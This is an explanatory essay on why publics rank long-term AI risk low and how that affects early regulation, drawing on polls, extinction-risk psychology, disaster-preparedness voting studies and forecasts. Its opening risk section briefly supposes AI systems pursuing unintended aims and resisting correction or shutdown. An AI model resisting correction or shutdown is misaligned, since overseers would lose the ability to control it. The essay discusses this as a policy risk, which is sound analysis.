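# Public apathy toward long-term AI risk and its effect on whether governments act early

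## What counts as apathy, and what counts as acting early

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that AI more capable than today's escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many people tell pollsters that they take this possibility seriously, but few of them let it decide how they vote. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

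The "don't care" in that title goes beyond what the poll measured. The pollsters asked what voters thought likely and what they ranked highest, and a person can care a good deal about an issue they rank third. The gap between the two answers is usually called apathy, but that word covers at least four states of mind, and each would give a government a different kind of public support to draw on.

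### The risk, and who has warned of it

Some people worry about long-term AI risk because companies are building AI systems that can plan and carry out increasingly long pieces of work with less supervision, and developers have no dependable way to make sure the systems pursue the intended aims. A system that pursued other aims, and was better than people at planning and persuasion, might resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. In the worst case, humanity would die out or survive with its prospects permanently ruined. Writers on the subject call a danger of that size an existential risk. The phrase "long-term" dates from a time when most of them placed the danger decades away, and it is still used even though some now expect trouble within years.

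On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of three companies building the most capable systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement from the same day.

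The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so a signatory could favour an international treaty or only more research. The list of names does show that the people building the technology were willing to say in public that it might kill everyone. One of the Center's stated purposes was to let experts who held this worry know how many others shared it.

Ordinary Americans did not rank AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics as an extinction risk. A month earlier, the research organisation Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 US adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It estimated that 42% of the population would pick nuclear war and 8% a pandemic, while AI came last at 4%.

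### Four states under one word

Someone who seems indifferent to long-term AI risk may never have heard of it, may not believe it, may believe it but rank other things higher, or may think nothing can be done. A government seeking public support for a new rule would face a different task in each case.

Information might be enough to win support from people who are unaware of the risk. But they often give pollsters an answer even before they have that information. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that the topic was probably new to most respondents and that surveys might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. A minister who mistakes such answers for firm support could lose that support as soon as opponents bring up cost.

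The unconvinced have heard the case and reject it. In November 2026, the Russian pollster Russian Field and the popular-science outlet Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online about whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control over AI real") reports that 59% thought the fears justified, 31% thought them exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to say. Repeating the warning to that 31% would probably achieve little. A government would need better evidence, or it could justify the rule by a harm they already consider real, such as fraud. They may also be right about the risk, in which case their lack of interest is not a problem to fix.

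When people believe in the risk but rank it low, a government can expect little punishment at the next election whether it passes a rule or drops it. Those with the most at stake then have more influence over the outcome, and in AI they will often be the companies the rule would bind.

Other people are resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up the film *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Psychologists would call this fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Its opposite is efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can take part in it. Louder warnings may not help a fatalist, and may make matters worse. He needs a reason to think that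 a rule would change something. Theusch is hardly indifferent, though, since his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

These distinctions narrow the possible explanations for the result in The Argument's poll. If the answers are taken at face value, the quarter of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked other issues higher were neither unaware nor unconvinced. They either gave the issue low priority or were resigned to it, and the two percentages cannot distinguish between these. Low priority and resignation also reinforce each other, since people who believe nothing can be done about a problem have a fairly good reason to vote on a different one.

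### Concern, salience and willingness to act

Much of the confusion about apathy comes from treating concern, salience and willingness to act as one measurement. Concern is whether people say a risk worries them when a pollster asks. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly people rank it against others. Willingness to act is whether they would do or give up something to address it, for example by switching their vote, writing to a legislator, or accepting slower or more expensive technology.

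Even stated concern is hard to interpret on its own. A 2023 YouGov poll found 18% of Americans very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" could mean that respondents thought the outcome was probable, thought it would be terrible if it happened, or felt anxious about it. It therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 72% of adults would say they worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. On extinction, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. A person could truthfully tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race and tell Rethink Priorities they rarely worried about AI in daily life.

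Changes in the figure are ambiguous in the same way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals may now think AI is more likely to end humanity, or they may just feel more hostile to AI and its makers.

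An invented example shows how the form of a question changes the figure. Suppose a pollster puts three questions to the same 1,000 people on the same evening:

- "How concerned are you that AI could escape human control?" Here 650 people say very or somewhat.
- "Which two of these twelve issues matter most to your vote?" AI is on the list, and 60 people choose it.
- "What is the most important problem facing the country?" There is no list, and four people mention AI.

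The pollster could report 65%, 6% or 0.4% depending on the question, although nobody has changed their mind. The direct question names the topic, and people can say they are worried without choosing it over other issues. The closed list also names the topic, but people have to pass over other issues to choose it. In the open question, they have to think of AI unprompted and then prefer it to everything else they might have mentioned.

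Real American polls from 2026 vary in much the same way. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents, when asked directly, said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Gallup asks the open question every month and puts answers of this sort under "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) shows that category at 1% in April and below 0.5% in the other six months from January to July. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership.

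On a closed list, the pollster decides which issues respondents can choose. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked for the biggest and second-biggest issues out of sixteen, so it did not record a respondent's third concern. Answers to open questions have to be sorted into categories afterwards, and somebody who told Gallup that AI was taking people's jobs might have been counted under unemployment. The choice of format seems to matter least for the top issue. Napolitan News Service (2026), an American pollster that uses both formats, found economic issues on top either way. The format can matter a great deal for lower-ranked issues such as AI.

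Some pollsters ask people to rate issues one by one, which works much like asking about a single issue directly, because a respondent can call everything important. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 48% of registered voters picked the cost of living as the top issue deciding their vote. Yet 42% also rated limits on building data centres for AI as very important or the most important issue. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found a similar contrast in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms. About eight in ten US adults told them it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. When they asked registered voters what the next Congress should treat as a high priority, about four in ten chose new laws on AI, against eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, as the National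 Herald reported in *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. The first question was about keeping control of AI and the second was about passing laws on it, so the difference in format does not explain the whole drop.

A voter who names AI as a top issue in a poll may be thinking of elections, wages or a nearby data centre rather than long-term AI risk. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which Marketplace discussed in *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), ranked AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh.

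Willingness to act is the hardest of the three to measure, because people can approve of a policy in a survey without giving anything up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but that figure doesn't show how many would accept a slower or more expensive product in return. Votes are also an imperfect test. According to the Los Angeles Times article, few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI. Voters who see no difference between the candidates on an issue have no reason to base their vote on it, however much they care.

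### Before a harm, after an incident, after a disaster

Early action means binding rules that a government adopts before the harm they address occurs on a large scale. Voluntary pledges, summit declarations and the 2023 statement do not count because they are not binding.

A hypothetical rule might require AI developers to prove they can shut down any system they run. A legislature might pass it before any system has resisted a shutdown, after one has resisted for an afternoon inside a company's own data centre and done little damage, or after one has resisted for weeks and thousands of people have died. Under the definition, the first two laws are early and the third is late. The two early laws would still come about in quite different ways. A legislature that acts before any incident has to rely on forecasts. One that acts after the minor incident has what political scientists call a focusing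 event, a sudden and visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda, and it may also have learned something about what the rule should say.

Whether a law counts as early depends on the harm in question. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, compared AI risk with pandemics in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He said pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was "not too early" to build guardrails and institutions for AI. A country that adopted pandemic preparedness rules in 2022 acted late for COVID-19 but early for a worse disease that has yet to appear. Late action is impossible for human extinction, because nobody would be left to legislate. A government that plans to wait for a disaster before regulating is therefore assuming that people will survive the first one and learn from it.

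### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main views of how public apathy affects whether governments act early. The first is that politicians follow voters, so binding rules will come only after a disaster as long as voters rank AI low. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would change how much the issue matters to voters. The second is that voters are right to rank AI low, because the danger is remote and uncertain, present harms deserve more attention, and rules written too soon will miss their target. The third, held by fatalists, is that companies and countries will go on building the technology whatever the public wants. The fourth is that the public is already worried and favours rules, and that politicians are the obstacle.

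Those who blame voters and those who blame politicians disagree about whether the public is indifferent, because they disagree about how much weight to give the 73% figure relative to the 6% figure. They also disagree about whether legislatures respond to public attention or to pressures that most voters never see. The case for waiting depends on how near the risk is and whether anyone knows enough yet to write a good rule. The dispute with the fatalists is about whether any rule could work, since if none could, even a frightened public and a willing parliament would achieve nothing.

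## The view that voters' indifference makes governments act late

Politicians who want to be re-elected have limited money, time and goodwill, and they tend to use them where voters will notice. People who hold this view think that is enough to explain why binding rules on AI would come late. Voters rank long-term AI risk low, so a politician who acts on it gives up something voters want and gets little in return, and only a disaster is likely to change that. The explanation doesn't require anyone to be corrupt or disbelieve the warnings.

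*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to AI. In mid-2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that democratic governments respond to public demand mainly on issues that voters rank high, and that officials and organised interests decide the others. In the United States, Trippenbach and colleagues expect this to favour the technology companies. They are campaigners, so they have an interest in concluding that public campaigns matter.

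Voters' indifference doesn't by itself make governments act late. When few voters care about an issue, the decision is left to whoever is paying attention, which could be a ministry or a determined legislator who wants a rule. Indifference causes delay only if most of those paying attention oppose a rule, or if the politicians who favour one think it isn't worth the trouble. Evidence about voters can't establish whether either condition holds, but it does show the public attitudes politicians have to work with.

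### Why a voter might set the danger aside

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels in time, place, likelihood and the people it would affect. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, list it among psychologists' explanations for people's failure to act on climate change. It might also apply to AI. For years most warnings put the danger decades away, the systems run in data centres that few people visit, and experts disagree about the odds. Human extinction ought to feel close in one respect, since it would kill the voters themselves, but they have no memory of anything like it to relate the warning to.

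When people expect extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a slight majority thought humanity would not go extinct, and most of the rest put extinction at least 500 years away. But people give much higher odds for the near future when asked for a probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked for the chance of extinction this century. The median answer was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one, though the difference between the countries could have been chance. Many people struggle with probabilities, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

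Another explanation is the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people can worry about only so much at once, so a new worry pushes out an old one. A voter who has fallen behind on the rent may believe that AI could end humanity and still not worry about it. If the hypothesis is right, voters could worry less about AI during a recession without changing their minds about how dangerous it is.

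This view fits how people rank extinction against other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 Americans in a separate survey ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. They also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue. Resignation doesn't seem to explain the low rank, since 92% of the first group thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

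Rankings of public concerns can't show that worry is finite, because some issue has to rank low however much people worry about all of them. A proper test would follow the same people over time to see whether their worry about AI falls when a new threat appears. People's attention or a legislature's time for new bills may also run out, and the political result would look much the same.

The low priority people give extinction risk doesn't seem to come from calculating probabilities either. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before it became the top priority, and the median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. They then tried to lower that threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They had one group first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, to emphasize how much larger the loss of all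 humanity would be. That group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group.

However, the two groups' priorities hardly differed. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risk), they averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that chance could explain. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh probabilities against stakes didn't change priorities either. This suggests that a campaign could persuade voters that the danger meets their own standard for urgency without getting them to give it higher priority. But both groups leaned slightly towards reducing extinction risk over the average of five current issues, which is some evidence against the view that the public is indifferent.

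### How bad people think extinction would be

Telling the public that AI could kill everyone may not be the most powerful argument for early action, though advocates often assume it is. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why. Schubert and colleagues used a slightly adapted version with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most of their participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. It is harder to say which is worse, the step from the first outcome to the second or the step from the second to the third.

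The first step causes four times as many deaths as the second. The second may still be a far greater loss if future lives count too, because people could rebuild after the lesser catastrophe but not after extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 lives could lie ahead, about a million times the number of people now alive. Parfit thought the second step was worse, but expected most people to disagree.

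Schubert and colleagues put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford, randomly assigning them to different versions of it. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was the worse one, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
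|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| The catastrophes leave people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Humanity, if it survives, reaches a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims. More people thought about what extinction would add when the victims were zebras, or when humans were sterilised and nobody died violently. A reminder about the long term doubled that share in both countries. The sterilisation version had a weaker effect in the United States, where its difference from the plain version fell just short of statistical significance. People who work on reducing existential risk consistently thought extinction was uniquely bad,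 so a warning that specialists understand as a threat to all future history may sound to voters like a catastrophe somewhat worse than other terrible ones.

This helps explain why specialists give the danger much more weight than voters do. It doesn't show that voters are indifferent, because a person can think extinction is only a little worse than the death of 80% of humanity and still very much want to avoid both. In a survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought extinction would be bad. On average, respondents also thought that reducing the risk deserved funding ahead of areas such as education and health care (5.4 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint). The majority's answer to Parfit's question isn't a mistake either, since some moral theories give no weight to people who will never exist.

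Both sets of experiments concern extinction in general. Voters might answer differently if asked about AI in particular, partly because AI also brings to mind jobs, fraud and electricity bills.

### Why a politician would wait

Voters' low ranking of AI would matter less if they rewarded prevention at the polls without thinking much about it. The best evidence that they don't comes from natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across roughly 3,100 counties, leaving out Alaska. They separated federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hazard mitigation. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government spent more there in the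 three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings, local disaster damage and the party's previous result there.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Their estimate for preparedness spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero, at −0.14 compared with 0.45 for relief on the same scale. Even the top of its 95% range was only about 0.07.

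Federal spending also favored disaster relief over preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra argue that this imbalance was costly, since they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage.

They reached that figure in two stages. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1% averted about $49 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles came to about $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved $7.37 in a single cycle.

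The saving recurs in later cycles, but Healy and Malhotra count it for less each time, because they assume the works wear out at 6% a year and they discount future savings at 4% a year. Together these rates divide the saving by about 1.47 for each four-year cycle. The sum of 7.37/1.47, 7.37/1.47² and so on without end is about $15.50. Healy and Malhotra round slightly differently and get $15.35.

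The sum is correct, but the estimate is much less precise than it looks. The standard error on the 0.105% figure implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less if governments do the most urgent ones first.

The way they measured spending probably inflates the figure too. They used the logarithm of dollars per head plus one, so that counties with no spending would count as zero. For a county at the national average of about $2.30 a head over two cycles, a 1% rise in spending raises dollars per head plus one by only about 0.7%. Correcting for this would lower the $15 estimate to about $11. Preparedness still pays for itself across the whole range, so the argument that governments underinvest in it still holds, but $15 is too uncertain to quote as a known rate of return.

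Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years, so "myopic" in their title doesn't mean that voters cared only about recent spending. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president could claim all the credit for them. Larger projects did no better than small ones.

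The form of the money mattered more, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes and relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic only in the sense that they are unwilling to spend on disasters before they happen.

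A rule requiring AI developers to prove that they can shut down their systems would be unrewarding for governments for the same reasons as other preparedness measures. It would give everyone a little protection but no direct payment. If it prevented a disaster, voters would have no way to see what would have happened without it.

Still, the disaster study supports only part of the claim that indifference delays governments. It shows that presidents gained no votes from preparedness and spent little on it, but they may have had other reasons for spending little, and the study covers only one office in one country. Voters can also value visible prevention. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% more favourable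 in those communities' counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

Floods and hurricanes are also an easier case than AI, because they recur. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University, argues that politics handles unprecedented catastrophes especially badly. The title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a pasture or a fishery each take a little too much until they ruin it. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture he gave for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that societies can overcome tragedies of the commons by learning from experience. They can't learn that way from a catastrophe that has never happened, or from one that nobody would survive.

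Wiener gives several reasons why people neglect these risks. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and for an unprecedented disaster there are none. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. And the threat of punishment afterwards deters too little, because a company can't pay for damage far beyond its own worth and a catastrophe might destroy the courts.

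The public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, but Wiener suggests that experts worry more about rare catastrophes. He thinks being unable to learn from experience is a better reason to act in advance than uncertainty is. He also warns that badly chosen precautions could create catastrophic risks of their own.

AI fits this account imperfectly, because films have supplied examples of disaster that history hasn't. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, note that how easily examples come to mind can push people towards action or inaction. The truck driver who thought of *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI had no trouble picturing a disaster. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such films help people imagine a loss of control but also make it seem like fiction.

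### What a politician gains from acting early

An example with invented numbers shows how the timing of a danger and voters' attention combine. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit now and prevents a loss of 100 units that would otherwise have a 5% chance of happening, spread evenly over the next ten years. The rule's expected benefit is then 0.5 units a year.

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it lies in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with each year's benefit counted at the end of the year, the ten years of benefits are worth about 4.3 units today, so the country gains much more from the rule than it gives up.

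The calculation is different for a politician who faces an election in two years and gets credit only for losses averted before then. The benefit in that period is 0.5/1.03 + 0.5/1.03², or about 0.96 units, against a cost of 1. If voters credit the politician with a tenth of that benefit, the reward is about 0.1. Even if a publicity campaign got voters to notice and credit all of it, the reward would still be less than the cost, because too little of the danger falls before the election.

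Now suppose the same 5% chance falls entirely within the next two years, at 2.5% a year. The benefit before the election is 2.5/1.03 + 2.5/1.03², or about 4.8 units. The politician breaks even if voters credit them with about a fifth of it.

| When the danger falls | Benefit to the country | Benefit before the election | Share of credit needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 4.3 | 0.96 | more than all of it |
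| Entirely within two years | 4.8 | 4.8 | about a fifth |

The politician stands to gain five times as much in one case as in the other, though the country benefits almost equally in both. Greater salience raises the share of the benefit that voters credit to the politician, while an earlier date for the danger raises the amount they can credit. The date that matters politically is the one voters expect. If they come to believe that AI could escape control before the next election, a politician has more to gain from a rule, even if AI hasn't risen in their ranking of issues and experts still expect the danger later.

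This result is due almost entirely to the election date, and the discount rate matters little. Even with no discounting, the evenly spread danger would give the politician exactly 1 unit of benefit before the election, just enough to cover the cost if voters credited all of it.

The example assumes that the politician feels the whole cost of the rule but gets only a tenth of the credit. If voters also noticed only a tenth of the cost, the rule would roughly break even. The assumption is fairly plausible for AI, because the companies that would pay for a rule will notice the cost even if nobody else does. The example also leaves out politicians' own beliefs about the future and assumes that voters give no credit before an election for protection they expect after it.

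### Whether voters are impatient, and whether the danger feels distant

Voters might well reward a government for a rule whose benefits come later, if they believed those benefits would arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, used a survey experiment to study why people give less support to policies with delayed benefits. They traced much of this apparent impatience to doubts that a policy would work over the long run and that later politicians would stick to it.

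Doubt can make a large difference to how a voter values the invented rule. A voter who rejected it out of impatience alone would have to discount the future at nearly 50% a year, which is hard to believe of anyone with a pension or a mortgage. But a voter who gives the rule one chance in five of working as promised would value the 4.3 units at about 0.85, less than the cost. That voter isn't being short-sighted, because anyone who has watched governments announce long-term plans and abandon them has grounds for doubt.

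If this objection is right, politicians still face the same problem, because voters who doubt a benefit are no more likely to reward it than impatient voters are. But the possible remedies are different. A government can't easily make people more patient, but it can make a rule harder to repeal, give a regulator its own budget, or publish the results of shutdown tests every year so that voters see some return on their money before the next election.

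Research on disasters also suggests that beliefs about policy affect support for preparing for them. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel, who found that opposition to preparedness came from missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not from a lack of experience with disasters.

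That finding offers some hope to advocates of early action, because information is easier to supply than experience. It also weakens the expectation that a disaster would persuade voters to support prevention, if people who have lived through disasters are no keener on it than anyone else. But information will be harder to supply for AI. Campaigners for flood defences can cite at least a rough estimate of the return on past spending, while nobody has a comparable estimate for a rule meant to prevent loss of control of AI.

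The evidence that psychological distance explains inaction is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Psychologists had applied the idea most often to climate change. Van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) reviewed that research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close to home, so distance can't be the main reason societies have been slow to act on it.

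Climate change may be a poor guide to whether long-term AI risk feels distant to people. They have had decades of news about climate change, and many have lived through heatwaves or floods that scientists connect with it, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. AI risk could therefore feel distant even though climate change doesn't, and only research on AI itself can show whether it does. The evidence from American elections applies in either case, because it shows what voters rewarded, whatever their reasons.

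If people see the danger from AI as close and still rank it low, competing worries and doubt about the remedy are likelier explanations, and advocates who try to make the danger feel closer will be addressing the wrong problem. A politician would still have more incentive to act if voters expected the danger sooner, as in the example, but only if those voters thought the rule would work.

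## The view that distant AI risks should wait

A government that delays a rule on long-term AI risk may be acting sensibly. It has limited time and money, some dangers never arrive, and a rule based on a wrong forecast can itself do harm. People who hold this view think it is good judgement to give distant risks less weight, so they see nothing to correct in voters who rank AI below healthcare and the cost of living. Many of them also think that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but they argue for waiting mainly on the grounds that the danger is remote, estimates of its probability are unreliable, and rules could be written too soon.

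### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known case for waiting in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars, and if people ever settle there, they will understand its problems far better than anyone on Earth does now. Working on those problems today would probably waste effort that could go to problems people already have.

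Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, people wouldn't wait until the last few years to work on deflecting it. Russell also disagreed with Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars. He thought AI companies, which are trying to build machines as capable as people, were more like an agency that plans to move humanity to Mars without considering what the settlers will breathe.

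Russell's point is that when work should start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long it will take to prepare. If the danger arrives in 2050 and a dependable way to control advanced AI takes ten years to develop, work can start as late as 2040. If it takes thirty years, work should have started in 2020. Nobody knows the arrival date or the development time, and a government that plans around the middle forecast for the danger will be late in about half the cases.

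The case for acting early is stronger for research than for law. Physicists know how an asteroid moves, so work on deflecting one is useful decades in advance, but someone writing AI safety rules in 2015 would have had to guess what kind of system to regulate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and the best-known advocates of waiting, make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it was useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

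### How far off the danger is

Ng's comparison looks weaker now, though people disagree about how much weaker. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It used a demanding definition, under which AI must outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. The median year was 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events.

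These forecasts are slow by the standards of the field, but even they don't make AGI as remote as overpopulation on Mars. A person who held both of the experts' median beliefs would see roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. A voter who was 30 in 2026 would be 54 in 2050.

Others expect it much sooner. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expected a profound jump in capabilities from a development 2 to 10 years away. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but that they also might not.

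The fast forecasts depend largely on whether AI can speed up the work of building better AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied this at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, reports in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that METR found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate by October 2026. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

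Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study, was about to sell shares to the public, and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises several arguments that the acceleration won't last, including Ramez Naam's argument that each further gain in AI research takes more money and computing power than the one before.

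Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette article *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something". But he also said that some of the most aggressive ideas about what AI would be able to do had proved correct. Those ideas dated from 10 or 15 years earlier, the period in which Ng made his remark.

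However, AGI could arrive long before any catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventions change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt them, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

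Slow adoption is good evidence about jobs but much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a system could escape from the company that built it before anyone else had adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic models had already reached real systems during testing by August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point for deliberate misuse. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), they note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

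### What AI researchers worry about

Advocates of waiting can also cite AI researchers, few of whom name existential risk as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote something named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

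A slightly larger group, 4.0%, worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction. For this reason Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". If nobody's answer fell under both headings, the two groups total 7.4%. Adding the answers about advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears raises the total to at most 12%. That is still a small minority, though no single worry attracted many more people.

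The question allowed only one answer, so it measured salience among researchers, not concern. An earlier survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a group that focuses on existential risk, asked for probabilities, and roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a number treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. That is a fair objection to using the answers as forecasts, but the two surveys are still consistent, because researchers, like voters, can think a catastrophe quite possible and name something else when asked for one worry.

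Neither survey reliably represents the profession. About 7.6% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues emailed started the survey, and only 5.3% finished it. O'Donovan's team collected the answers more than two years before METR's study, so the 3.4% figure may be out of date.

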